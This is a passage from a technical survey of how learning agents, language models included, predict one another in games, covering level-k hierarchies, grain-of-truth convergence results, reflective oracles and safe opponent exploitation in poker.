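The claim that models keep the same level comes mainly from a public goods game. Four players each have 20 tokens per round, and each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to each player. People's contributions fell by an average of 0.91 tokens per round over ten rounds. The models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size, and even the 32-billion-parameter model usually kept contributing when the prompt made clear it was the last round.

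This is good evidence that the models did not adjust their play as people do, but weak evidence about their levels. A player gets back only 0.4 of each token they contribute, whatever the others do, so every level above 0 should contribute nothing. A model that contributes half its tokens is probably cooperating or following a habit. Teo also tested how the 32-billion-parameter model responded when told what the others contributed. It raised its own contribution by about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens for each extra token they contributed, as many people do. The model could therefore respond to others, but it did not use this ability well from round to round.

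The result may not apply to stronger models. Teo notes that the frontier models in Affonso's study did defect in the last round of games with a known end. In another experiment Teo cites, stronger models guessed about 18 in the guessing game, while people guessed 37. If everyone else guesses 37 on average, the winning number is about 25, so these models reasoned too many steps ahead to do well against people.

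*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* argues that people and reasoning models face different kinds of limits on their level of reasoning. People usually stop after one or two steps, even with time and paper, because of limits such as working memory. A model is limited by its computing budget, the length of text it can handle and its training data. If that is right, a forecaster cannot safely apply the human average to a language model, and a model's level could change with its computing budget or the wording of its prompt.

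### Building agents from levels

Level-k reasoning can supply the partner models that a best-response planner needs. At a crossing, for example, a level-0 driver might keep going regardless of other traffic. A level-1 driver then waits, and a level-2 driver goes because they expect the other driver to wait. A planner that sees a car approaching without slowing down cannot tell whether the driver is at level 0 or level 2. This matters because the level-2 driver may brake if they see that the planner's car is not waiting, while the level-0 driver will keep going.

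In 2022, Atrisha Sarkar, Kate Larson and Krzysztof Czarnecki built a hierarchy for driving with a more realistic level 0. Their level-0 drivers follow simple programs that react to traffic, because a model in which they steered at random would predict traffic poorly. The vehicle's planner responds to a population of both strategic and non-strategic drivers, so it need not assume that everyone is exactly one level below it. Tests on two large datasets of real driving supported this choice of level 0.

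Level-k training has also helped agents cooperate in Hanabi, a card game in which agents trained by self-play develop private conventions. In 2021, Brandon Cui, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues trained a series of agents, starting from a partner that plays at random. Hints from this partner have no hidden meaning, so the level-1 agent can learn only from what they directly reveal about the cards. The level-2 agent learns to give hints that are useful to a partner that takes them literally. Because separate training runs start from the same random player, they are more likely to end up with compatible strategies.

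Cui and colleagues trained all the levels at the same time, each against the current version of the level below. They also trained another agent to best-respond to the levels, which improved the results. The agents worked well with unfamiliar partners, including a program that imitates human players. Unlike other-play, the method does not require the designer to know the game's symmetries.

Off-belief learning, which Hu and other colleagues introduced the same year, gives the designer more control over how conventions form. The agent interprets its partner's past moves as if the partner had followed a fixed starting policy, such as random play, but assumes that both will play well from now on. If the starting policy is random, the agent learns to rely only on what hints directly reveal. The resulting policy can then serve as the starting policy for another round of training, which adds conventions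 one level at a time. In theory, each round leads to a unique policy, so separately trained agents should learn compatible ones.

Starting from random play helps less when it gives the next level no reason to prefer one convention to another. In the lever game, each of the nine 1-point levers is worth 0.1 on average with a random partner, and the tenth lever is worth 0.09, so level 1 is indifferent among the nine. If it chooses among them at random, every higher level does the same, and two such agents rarely choose the same lever. Agents trained with other-play avoid this by choosing the tenth lever.

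## Whether learning agents can come to predict each other

A level-k agent keeps the same model of its partner however often they interact. Agents that learn from repeated interaction can do better, because each round gives them new evidence about the others. If agents that forecast, best-respond and update eventually forecast each other correctly, they would reach an equilibrium without anyone having selected it. They would also have learned each other's conjectures from experience, whereas Aumann and Brandenburger had to assume that knowledge.

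### A prior with a grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* that learning agents can come to predict each other. In their model, agents repeat a game forever, see all past actions and know their own payoffs. Each agent starts with a prior over the others' strategies for the whole repeated game, updates it by Bayes' rule, and always follows the plan with the highest expected discounted payoff given its beliefs. The agents need not know each other's payoffs or believe that the others are rational.

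The main condition is that each agent's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive weight, however small, to the strategies the others actually follow. Then, for any ε above zero, play almost surely eventually comes within ε of an approximate equilibrium of the repeated game and stays there. In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain more than ε by deviating.

A small weight is enough because it limits how often the agent can be badly surprised. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 1/1000 to its partner's true strategy, which is deterministic. Over any number of rounds, the agent must give a probability of at least 1/1000 to the partner's actual sequence of moves. That probability is the product of the probabilities it gave to the partner's actual move in each round. The agent can therefore give the partner's actual next move a probability of 1/2 or less at most nine times,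 because ten such forecasts would bring the product below 1/1000.

One of Kalai and Lehrer's examples uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Take the payoffs from earlier, where mutual cooperation pays 8, mutual defection pays 5, and a lone defector gets 10 while its partner gets 0. Let δ be 0.9. Each agent believes that its partner will either never defect first or cooperate until some particular round and then defect. Each also expects its partner to answer any defection with permanent defection. Suppose each gives a probability of 1/2 to its partner never defecting first, 1/4 to a first defection in round 1, 1/8 to one in round 2, and so on. Cooperating throughout then has an expected discounted payoff of about 64, compared with about 54 for defecting at once, and no plan to defect later beats cooperating throughout. Both agents therefore cooperate, and after five rounds each is 97 percent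 sure that the other will never defect first, which is true.

Suppose instead that each agent is 95 percent sure its partner will defect in round 2, and spreads the remaining 5 percent over the other possibilities. Defecting at once is worth about 55 and waiting a round about 53, so both defect in round 1 and forever after. Their forecasts soon become correct here too, but neither learns that the other would have cooperated for longer if it had held a different belief.

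The theorem therefore does not solve equilibrium selection. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), makes the same point about a related result, noting that agents can converge to an equilibrium without cooperating and that the outcome depends on their priors. The agents also learn only about situations that arise. A firm that stays out of a market because it expects a price war may never discover that the incumbent would have accommodated it.

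### Why ordinary priors lack one

An agent's partner is also best-responding to a prior, so the partner's true strategy may be complicated. The agent has to include that strategy in its own prior, which in turn affects its own strategy. This is hard to do with nested models. An agent that models its partner at levels 0 to 3 acts at level 4. If it meets an identical agent, neither gives any weight to the other's true strategy, unless a lower-level model happens to behave the same way. Adding levels doesn't help, because it raises both agents' levels equally. Even an agent that considers every finite level has this problem, because its own reasoning draws on all of them and so isn't at any finite level.

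In 2006, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz extended Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to I-POMDP agents, which might be unable to see each other's actions. They proved that if the agents' priors are compatible with the truth, play approaches a subjective equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each agent best-responds to its beliefs and nothing it observes contradicts them, though it may still be wrong about what it never observes. But they had difficulty demonstrating this convergence on a computer, because it was hard to find priors that were both natural and compatible with the truth. They saw this as an argument against using equilibrium to choose actions in such games.

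Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, show how a natural prior can fail in matching pennies, the coin game Rowena and Colin played earlier. Rowena now wins 1 from Colin if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Suppose both use fictitious play: each assumes the other has a fixed but unknown chance of showing heads, with every value equally likely at first. This prior includes the equilibrium strategy of showing heads half the time. But each player's best response to the beliefs formed from it is to show one side for certain, unless the other player has shown heads and tails equally often. Rowena shows whichever side Colin has shown more often, and Colin shows the opposite of the side Rowena has shown more often.

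If both players break ties by showing heads, Colin shows heads once, tails five times, heads nine times, tails thirteen times, and so on, with each run four rounds longer than the last. Before round 14, Rowena thinks Colin has about a 60 percent chance of showing heads, but he is certain to. Neither player ever learns to predict the other, although each player's share of heads approaches one half over time, and someone who saw only the totals might conclude that they had learned the equilibrium. A third person who noticed the runs could beat either of them almost every round.

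### The conflict between predicting and optimising

Rowena could adopt a broader prior that includes runs, cycles and copying, but no prior can cover every strategy. For any rule that forecasts Colin's next move, Colin has a strategy that shows tails whenever the rule gives heads a probability above one half, and heads otherwise. Against this strategy, the rule's forecast is off by at least one half in every round.

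In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1997) asked whether a broad but incomplete prior might be enough for players to learn to predict each other. Suppose each player can learn to predict every strategy on some list, such as all strategies that depend only on the last three rounds. If each player also had a best response on the list, each would play a strategy that the other could learn to predict, and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem would apply.

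Nachbar proved that in many games no neutral list can meet both requirements. A list is neutral, roughly, if it does not depend on the payoffs, treats the players and their actions alike, and includes simple variants of any strategy on it. For any strategy that randomises, the list must also include a strategy that always picks an action the randomising one might have picked.

Matching pennies shows why. Suppose Colin's best response is a strategy s on the list that never randomises, such as showing whatever Rowena showed last. For any such s, Rowena has a strategy that computes each move of s and matches it. This strategy is a simple variant of s with the roles swapped, so it is on the list too. If Rowena used it, Colin would learn to predict her and would foresee losing every round. But he could break even on average by tossing a coin, so continuing with s could not be his best response.

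Allowing random strategies doesn't solve the problem. If a random strategy is a best response, so is every fixed strategy that it mixes. Neutrality requires one of those fixed strategies to be on the list, and the same argument shows that it can't be a best response.

Suppose a player assumes that its opponent is using one of a list of strategies that depend only on the last three rounds. In practice, the player's best response has to depend on more than three rounds, because the player must first work out which strategy it is facing. If both players reason this way, each adopts a strategy that is not on the other's list and does something the other was certain would not happen.

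The theorem applies to matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and the battle of the sexes however patient the players are. If the players are impatient enough, it also applies to any other two-player game in which neither player has an action that is always at least as good as the rest. Nachbar claims only that caution about the opponent is not enough to guarantee that learning succeeds in these games, not that learning must fail. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extended the result.

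Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that players need to be able to learn only the strategies that would be optimal to play, whereas Nachbar requires them to be able to learn every strategy on a list. Under this weaker requirement, Bayesian players can learn an equilibrium in an important class of games that includes coordination games. The conflict remains in games like matching pennies, where each player gains by being hard to predict.

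### Opponents with private payoffs

Foster and Young reach a stronger conclusion for agents that do not know each other's exact payoffs, without assuming anything about the agents' priors. Suppose Colin gets a prize when the coins differ, which he values at 1.03 if he shows tails and 0.96 if he shows heads. Rowena does not know these numbers. If Colin cares only about the current round, he is willing to randomise only if he thinks Rowena will show heads with probability exactly 0.96/1.99, or about 48.24 percent.

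Colin's forecast can depend only on his prior and the moves so far. If nature drew his payoffs from a continuous range before the game, the chance that his forecast ever exactly equals the value that would make him indifferent between the two sides of his coin is zero. The same is true of Rowena, so in every round each of them shows one side for certain. If both were good forecasters, each would be nearly sure which side the other was about to show. But then Rowena would match Colin's coin and Colin would avoid matching hers, and these cannot both happen. So in every round, at least one of them must forecast badly.

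Players who care about the future are harder to analyse because they might follow patterns without randomising. Foster and Young proved that the result still holds for two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium uses all the actions. For almost all small random changes to the payoffs, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never comes close to equilibrium. If the changes follow a normal distribution, this happens with positive probability whatever the original game was, because the changes might turn it into a game of this kind.

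The argument relies on agents that optimise exactly. An agent that uses a logit response randomises whenever two actions have nearly equal expected payoffs, so the payoffs don't have to be exactly equal. Foster and Young use this in *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*. Each agent adopts a hypothesis about the others, responds to it almost optimally, tests it frequently against their recent actions, and switches to a new one when it fails. Play is then close to an equilibrium of the repeated game most of the time. In effect, the agents search at random until their hypotheses fit each other, which can take a very long time in a large game.

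### Programs that reason about each other

Even when the payoffs are known, computer programs can fail to predict each other. If Rowena's program predicts Colin's by running it, and Colin's program predicts Rowena's the same way, each simulation starts another and neither program finishes.

Giving each program a prior over many possible programs does not remove the circle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem with repairing a prior that lacks a grain of truth. If the second agent's prior excludes the first agent's strategy and we add it, the second agent's best response changes. We then have to add that new strategy to the first agent's prior, which changes the first agent's best response, and so on. To avoid this, we need a set of strategies that already contains the best responses to priors over that set. The set of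 all computable strategies does not work, because the ideal agent that plans with a prior over all of them is not itself computable.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) solved this problem with a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein and others had introduced a year earlier. A program can query the oracle about whether another program, given some input, will produce a certain output with probability above p. The oracle returns yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return a random answer. The program being asked about can use the same oracle.

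Suppose Rowena's program asks an oracle whether Colin's program will show heads with probability above one half, and shows heads if the answer is yes. Colin's program asks the same about Rowena's and shows tails if the answer is yes. If the oracle answered yes to Rowena's program with certainty, her program would show heads, so Colin's would show tails and the answer would be false. A certain no would also be false. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer each question by tossing a fair coin, so that both programs show heads half the time. Each program then predicts the other correctly, and they play the equilibrium.

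In the stag hunt, requiring the oracle to be consistent does not determine which equilibrium the hunters play. Suppose each hunter's program chooses Stag if the oracle answers yes when asked whether its partner will choose Stag with a probability above 7/8. The oracle can consistently answer yes to both hunters, no to both, or yes 7/8 of the time to each. These correspond to the game's three equilibria. Two hunters that consult the same oracle will coordinate, but whoever supplies the oracle selects the equilibrium.

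With a reflective oracle, programs can compute a set of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses to priors over the set itself. The set therefore contains the grain of truth that Kalai and Lehrer require. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that the 2016 paper did not fully prove this for Kalai and Lehrer's own setting, and they supply the proof. In a known repeated game with computable payoffs, Bayesian agents that use the same oracle converge to an equilibrium, even in matching pennies.

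Wyeth and colleagues also explain why the earlier impossibility results do not apply. Nachbar's argument works only if every random strategy has a matching fixed one, and the set Wyeth and colleagues use contains random strategies without a match. Foster and Young's argument works only if payoffs can take any value in a continuous range. Here there are only countably many possibilities, and the oracle can influence the agents' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

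A Bayesian agent that does not know what game it is playing may never try an action that it wrongly thinks is too dangerous. Both papers therefore use Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best plan for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. A hunter who is 60 percent sure that its partner always hunts stags, and otherwise expects hares, would choose Stag 60 percent of the time, although Hare is its best response. This lowers the hunter's expected payoff at first but keeps it exploring. As it gathers evidence, it draws the right hypothesis more often. When agents use this rule, the probability that each agent's strategy is nearly a best response to the others approaches 1.

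No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly. Some of these oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce estimates that approach the right answers, but with no way to tell how close they are. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers limit-computability a major advantage of the approach. The assumption that all the agents share an oracle is harder to justify. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture, but they do not see how to defend it in general. It is least plausible for agents whose designers have never coordinated, which is also the case where forecasting matters most.

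### Agents that predict their own actions

The agents in these theorems are uncertain about the rest of the world but treat their own choices as separate from it. Meulemans and colleagues instead study embedded agents, which hold beliefs about a universe that includes themselves. An embedded agent predicts its own future actions along with everything else, so its actions can be evidence about what similar agents will do.

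If an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what its partner will choose, cooperating can be the best action even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the agent thinks its partner will make the same choice with probability s. The expected payoff is 8s for cooperating and 5s + 10(1 − s) for defecting, so cooperating is better when s is above 10/13, or about 77 percent. Such an agent would cooperate with an exact copy of itself. Classical game theorists reject this reasoning because the agent's choice does not cause the copy's choice, and defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the copy does. Philosophers still disagree about which view is right.

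Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents whose priors contain a grain of truth approach a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent acts optimally given its beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions are linked to those of others. It need not be a Nash equilibrium, as the cooperating copies show. Correct forecasts therefore lead to Nash equilibrium only if agents also treat their choices as independent of everyone else's.

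Meulemans and colleagues designed another oracle, the reflective universal inductor, to supply the grain of truth. It answers questions about the predictions of an ideal Bayesian forecaster whose hypotheses include universes with agents that consult the same forecaster. Unlike a reflective oracle, it does not assign arbitrary outputs to programs that never finish. The tradeoff is that all the agents must have the same prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

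Their prior gives more weight to universes that a shorter program can describe. A shorter program can describe two agents that share code than two unrelated ones, so the prior favours universes with similar agents. This is reasonable for two copies of one model. A stranger's program may also resemble the agent's own, but the agent should look for evidence of the resemblance before relying on it.

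Meulemans and colleagues regard a neural network trained on records of agents that predict each other as a practical counterpart to the inductor. The network can forecast an agent's next move without simulating the agent, so it never enters an endless loop. However, its training limits the accuracy of its forecasts, and none of the convergence theorems apply to it.

### Language models as learning agents

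In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) argues that a language model behaves less like an exact optimiser than like an agent that samples a hypothesis about its opponent and responds to that hypothesis. Kang proves that such agents eventually play close to an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. Simpler agents that predict only the next move and respond to it eventually play close to an equilibrium of the single round, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

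The proof assumes a grain of truth and excludes the games in which Norman found that the conflict persists. In those games, the most each player could get by announcing an action to an opponent who then best-responds is less than what that player can guarantee itself against an opponent who only wants to hurt it. The theorem covers the stag hunt, where a hunter gets 9 by announcing Stag and a hostile partner can hold it to 7. It does not cover matching pennies, where a player who announces an action always loses but can otherwise break even on average.

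Kang tested the idea with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, in five repeated games ranging from the prisoner's dilemma to a contest over marketing promotions. As the theory predicted, agents that inferred the opponent's strategy and planned ahead could sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards, while those that looked only one move ahead generally could not. But each agent played against a copy that used the same decision rule, and copies are much more likely than agents from different developers to have a grain of truth about each other. The evidence that language models learn in a Bayesian way also comes from settings that stay the same over time, whereas a learning opponent changes its behavior.

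### Where simple learning rules lead

Most learning programs do not keep a prior over strategies. They adjust their behaviour a little at a time in response to results. In 2003, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell studied uncoupled rules of this kind, in which an agent's adjustments may depend on its own payoffs and on what everyone does, but not on the others' payoffs. If x stands for everyone's current mixed strategies, such a rule has the form

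dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(x, uᵢ).

They proved that no smooth rule of this form leads to Nash equilibrium in every game, even if we consider only games with a single equilibrium. The obstacle is missing information rather than a lack of intelligence. Each agent's part of the equilibrium depends on the others' payoffs, as Rowena's depends on how Colin values his prizes, and smooth adjustment does not reliably reveal those payoffs.

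Jason Milionis, Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues showed in 2023 that sharing payoffs does not guarantee that agents will reach a Nash equilibrium. They considered fixed, continuous rules that turn the agents' current strategies into their next ones, and that allow play to settle at any of the equilibria rather than steering everyone to one chosen in advance. For some games, no such rule leads to the Nash equilibria from every starting point, even if it uses everyone's payoffs. These games have unusual coincidences in their payoffs, but a similar result for approximate equilibria covers a set of games that could come up if payoffs were drawn at random.

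Simple rules converge in some important cases. In potential games such as the stag hunt, agents that take turns switching to better actions always reach a pure-strategy equilibrium, because every switch raises the potential. In two-player zero-sum games, the long-run averages of fictitious play approach an equilibrium, though the players' moves in any round may stay far from it. Lloyd Shapley found in 1964 that in other games even these averages can cycle forever.

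A weaker goal is achievable in every game. After T rounds, an agent can calculate its regret for not having switched from action a to a′, which is how much more it would have earned by playing a′ every time it played a. In 2000, Hart and Mas-Colell gave a simple uncoupled rule that makes every such regret vanish on average. Under this rule, the agent switches from its last action to another with a probability that grows with its regret for not having made that switch in the past. When all the agents' regrets vanish, the record of their joint play satisfies the inequalities that define a correlated equilibrium. The agents don't need an external signal such as a traffic light, because they coordinate through their shared history of play.

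This result concerns averages over a long record, so it gives a forecaster little help with the next move. Knowing the other agent's learning rule can be far more useful. If Rowena knew that Colin was using fictitious play, she could compute his next move from her own past moves and win every round, even though his play would still look balanced in the long run. If Colin had changed his rule without her noticing, relying on the old one would make her own moves predictable.

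## Limiting the damage from a wrong model of the others

A best response is fragile because it is optimized for one forecast of the other players, without regard for how it would perform if that forecast were wrong. Rowena's best response, for example, could do badly if Colin changed his learning rule. An agent can protect itself by giving up some of the gain it expects. In two-player zero-sum games, it can often remove most of the risk by giving up a modest amount.

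### Risk and gain in rock-paper-scissors

Exploitability measures the risk. In symbols, for a strategy σ₁ in a game whose value to the first agent is v,

ex(σ₁) = max over σ₂ of [v − u₁(σ₁, σ₂)].

The earlier rock-paper-scissors opponent plays Rock half the time and Paper and Scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing Paper gains 0.25 per round on average against this opponent, but could lose 1 per round if the opponent switches to Scissors.

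Compared with always playing Paper, playing it a third of the time and the equilibrium strategy otherwise cuts both the gain and the risk to a third. Another strategy gains twice as much as this mixture at the same risk.

| Strategy | Rock, Paper, Scissors | Gain against the model | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium** | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Simple blend** | 2/9, 5/9, 2/9 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
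| **Better compromise** | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| **Best response** | 0, 1, 0 | 1/4 | 1 |

The blend loses an average of 1/3 to an opponent who switches to Scissors, but nothing to one who switches to Paper. Exploitability depends only on the largest possible loss, so the agent can also accept a loss of 1/3 to Paper without becoming more exploitable. It can therefore stop playing Scissors, which does badly against someone who favours Rock.

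### The restricted Nash response

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, introduced a general way to find such compromises. The agent solves a modified game in which the opponent has to follow the model with probability p and is otherwise free to do as much damage as it can. The agent's equilibrium strategy in this game is called a restricted Nash response. It maximises

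p × (payoff against the model) + (1 − p) × (worst-case payoff).

A strategy with the same or lower exploitability cannot earn more against the model, because it would then have a higher total in this formula.

Against the opponent who favours Rock, the response is the equilibrium strategy whenever p is below 2/3, because the opponent can use its free moves to make all three actions equally frequent overall. At p = 2/3, the model alone produces Rock a third of the time, so the free moves can't offset the bias at any higher p, and the response changes to (1/3, 2/3, 0). At p = 8/9 it changes again, to pure Paper, because Paper is then the best choice even if the opponent uses every free move to play Scissors.

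Johanson and colleagues suggest treating p as the share of play that the model gets right. Suppose the agent has a model of an old version of a program and expects the new version to behave the same way 75 percent of the time. The response at p = 0.75 is (1/3, 2/3, 0). If the other 25 percent goes as badly as possible, this response still wins an average of about 0.04 per round, while always playing Paper loses about 0.06.

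The choice of p gives only rough control over risk in a game this small. An agent that wants an exploitability of 1/6 should play (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), but that strategy is a restricted response only at p = 2/3, where it ties with many other strategies.

### Tests in poker

Johanson and colleagues tested the method on two-player limit Texas hold'em with the poker programs of the time. They modeled each opponent by recording its actions, typically over 5 million hands, and then computed a best response and a restricted response. The restricted response had an exploitability of about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand, compared with a loss of 750 thousandths for a player who always folds.

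The table shows the results for responses to A60, a weak program.

| Strategy | Winnings against A60 | Average against seven other programs |
|---|---|---|
| **Best response to A60** | 2,170 | −472 |
| **Restricted response to A60** | 582 | 7 |
| **Approximate equilibrium** | 93 | 51 |

The best response to A60 won heavily against it but lost heavily to every other program. Even A60 beat all the best responses designed for other programs. The restricted response won much more from A60 than the equilibrium strategy did. It roughly broke even against the other programs, where the equilibrium strategy did better.

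Small differences between opponents also mattered. Two of the programs differed only in how long their developers had run the same algorithm. The best response to the first won 106 from it, but the best response to the second won only 75 from the first. The corresponding restricted responses won 111 and 105.

Few agents can watch an opponent for millions of hands before playing. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes an agent that builds its model during the match. It starts with the equilibrium strategy and counts the opponent's actions in groups of similar situations. It treats a deviation as real only when the statistical evidence is strong, and then assumes the smallest deviation that fits the evidence. It computes restricted responses for several values of p and calculates the exact exploitability of each one before using it. A bad model can therefore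 reduce the agent's winnings, but cannot push its exploitability above the chosen limit.

In Leduc hold'em, a simplified poker game with six cards, a restricted response with p = 0.5 captured 46 percent of the possible gain from one opponent and was 6 percent as exploitable as the best response. A simple blend using the same information had an exploitability of 2.04, more than 13 times the limit, while the new method stayed at 0.15.

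The check requires a game small enough to compute the worst case exactly. In a larger version of Leduc, the agent often needed longer matches before it had enough evidence to deviate from equilibrium. Johanson and Bowling, in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, had already addressed incomplete data by letting p differ between situations, so that an agent can rely more on its model where it has more data.

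### Staking only what the opponent has given away

A limit of 0.15 chips per hand still allows an expected loss of 150 chips over 1,000 hands. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) sets a stricter standard. The agent's expected winnings over the whole match must average at least the value of the game per round, whatever the opponent does. The agent can therefore risk only what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes.

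In one version of this approach, the agent keeps an allowance k, which starts at 0. In each round it can use any strategy whose exploitability is at most k. If it plays strategy σ and the opponent chooses action a, the new allowance is

k′ = k + u₁(σ, a) − v.

The allowance can never become negative, because the agent never risks more than it has.

The payoff in this formula is an average over the agent's own random choices. Suppose the agent plays the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors and happens to choose Paper against Rock. It wins 1, but its expected payoff was 0, so the allowance does not change. An agent that risked such lucky wins would not be safe, because good and bad luck average out, while the losses from its risks would remain.

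Suppose the game includes the earlier losing action, Pass. If the opponent passes while the agent plays the equilibrium strategy, the agent's allowance rises to 1. The agent can then risk a round of pure Paper against an opponent who seems to favour Rock. If the opponent chooses Scissors, the allowance falls to 0 and the agent goes back to the equilibrium strategy, having lost nothing overall.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the agent never gets this chance. Its allowance stays at 0 even if the opponent always plays Rock, because no action loses on average against the equilibrium strategy.

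Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, solve this for symmetric zero-sum games by letting the agent risk a small fixed amount of its own payoff. The agent's total expected loss never exceeds the difference between the best and worst payoffs in a single round (2 in rock-paper-scissors), however long the match lasts. If the opponent keeps playing the same exploitable strategy and the equilibrium uses every action, the agent's winnings eventually grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

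At first, the agent mostly plays the equilibrium strategy and puts a small weight on a second strategy that it learns from its results. It doubles this weight only when it estimates that it has already earned enough from learning to cover the larger risk. If the first three stages earn 1, 2 and 4 units and the fourth loses its whole stake of 8, the agent is down by only 1.

The guarantee can take a long time to become useful. Against the opponent who plays Rock half the time, the bounds in the proof ensure a profit only after about a million rounds, although the agent may start winning much sooner.

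All these methods compare the agent with an equilibrium strategy, but programs for large games have only approximate ones. Jeary and Turrini (2023) extend safe exploitation to this case in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) proposes a looser standard called adaptation safety, under which trying to exploit an opponent must not make a program more exploitable.

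Poker players often fold without showing their cards, so an agent may also need to take risks to learn how its opponent plays. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies the same worst-case limit to these risks as to those taken to win money.

### Why caution can prevent cooperation

Planning for the worst case makes sense in a two-player zero-sum game, because whatever hurts the agent helps its opponent. In the stag hunt, a partner has no such motive. If one hunter chooses Stag, the other gets 9 by joining in and 8 by hunting hares, so hurting the first hunter would lower its own payoff by 1.

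A restricted response assumes that the partner plays Hare whenever it isn't following the model. Suppose the model predicts Stag 90 percent of the time. If the model is right, Stag is the best response. But if the agent assumes that the partner follows the model only with probability p, the overall chance of Stag is 0.9p. Stag is the better choice only if that chance is above 7/8, which requires p to be above about 97 percent. An agent that trusts its model slightly less will choose Hare. If its partner reasons the same way, both get 7 instead of 9.

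Safe exploitation has a similar problem. A hunter can guarantee itself 7 by choosing Hare, and it gets 8 if its partner chooses Stag, so each such round adds 1 to its allowance. Choosing Stag risks the full 7. The hunter would therefore join in once only after its partner had hunted the stag alone seven times, for a payoff of 0 each time, and few partners would keep choosing Stag for that long.

An equilibrium strategy is also no longer a safe starting point, so an agent has to compare its plans with the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. An agent's caution can change the behavior it is trying to predict. In a stag hunt, a partner who learns that the agent always hunts hares will do the same, so the agent's pessimistic prediction comes true.

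### Different standards for different partners

Rob Powers and Yoav Shoham proposed a less pessimistic set of criteria in 2004, for agents that play the same game many times. The designer first chooses a target class of opponents that the agent is likely to meet. The agent should then achieve the following averages, up to a small error:

- Against any opponent in the target class, it should earn about as much as a best response would.
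- Against a copy of itself, it should earn at least as much as in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both agents.
- Against anyone else, it should earn about as much as it can guarantee itself.

In the stag hunt, the target class might be partners that choose Stag with some fixed probability. An agent could start with ten rounds of Stag, then estimate this probability and best-respond, switching to Hare for good if its average payoff stays too low. Two copies of this agent would both start with Stag and get 9 in every round. Against a partner that always chooses Hare, the agent would get 0 instead of 7 in each of the first ten rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, this lowers its average payoff from 7 to 6.93, a small loss for finding out whether the partner will cooperate.

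The agent can risk this test because the match is long and no single loss is disastrous. A hunter that meets its partner only once has no later rounds in which to recover, and neither does a driver who misjudges another car.

The target class has to be limited, because no agent can learn to predict every possible opponent. Powers and Shoham first considered opponents whose strategy never changes and later extended the approach to opponents with limited memory. Testing is riskier against opponents with memory, since an agent that defects once as a test in the repeated prisoner's dilemma may find that its partner never cooperates again. The criterion for copies also gives no guarantee about other developers' agents, which may be equally sensible but start with a different test.

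### When the forecast of intentions is wrong

A forecast can be inaccurate even without a hostile opponent. In a single stag hunt, the error lowers the agent's expected payoff only if it changes the agent's choice. If the partner will choose Stag with probability 0.8, an agent that predicts 0.5 still chooses Hare, the better action, and loses nothing. An agent that predicts 0.9 chooses Stag and earns 0.6 less on average than it would from Hare. For any prediction in this game, the average loss is at most eight times the error in the predicted probability.

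*Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions* (Hoang and Low, 2013) proves a similar result for planning over many steps. Its planner, I-POMDP Lite, assumes that the other agent can see the state and reasons by a cognitive hierarchy. The planner can therefore predict the other agent's actions in each state without tracking that agent's beliefs, which makes planning much faster than in a full I-POMDP.

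Let ε be the largest error in any predicted action probability, |V| the number of actions the other agent has, |O| the number of observations the planner can receive, R the largest payoff in one step and γ the discount factor. After n rounds of the planning calculation, the loss from the inaccurate forecast is at most

2ε|V|R [γⁿ⁻¹ + (1 + 3γ|O|/(1 − γ))/(1 − γ)].

Halving the error therefore halves the bound, which is a reason to improve the forecasts. But the bound is a very loose estimate of the actual loss. One of Hoang and Low's test games has three actions, eight observations and a discount factor of 0.95, which gives a bound of about 55,000εR. If payoffs lie between −R and R, the total loss can't exceed 40R, so the bound is informative only when every predicted probability is within about 0.0007 of the truth.

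Their experiments give a better idea of how much a wrong model can hurt a planner's performance. A full I-POMDP planner and I-POMDP Lite each played this zero-sum game against two opponents. One opponent had only partial information about the state, as the I-POMDP planner assumed, and the other saw the full state, as I-POMDP Lite assumed.

| Planner | Opponent with partial information | Opponent that saw everything |
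|---|---|---|
| **I-POMDP** | 13.3 | −37.9 |
| **I-POMDP Lite** | 17.4 | 24.7 |
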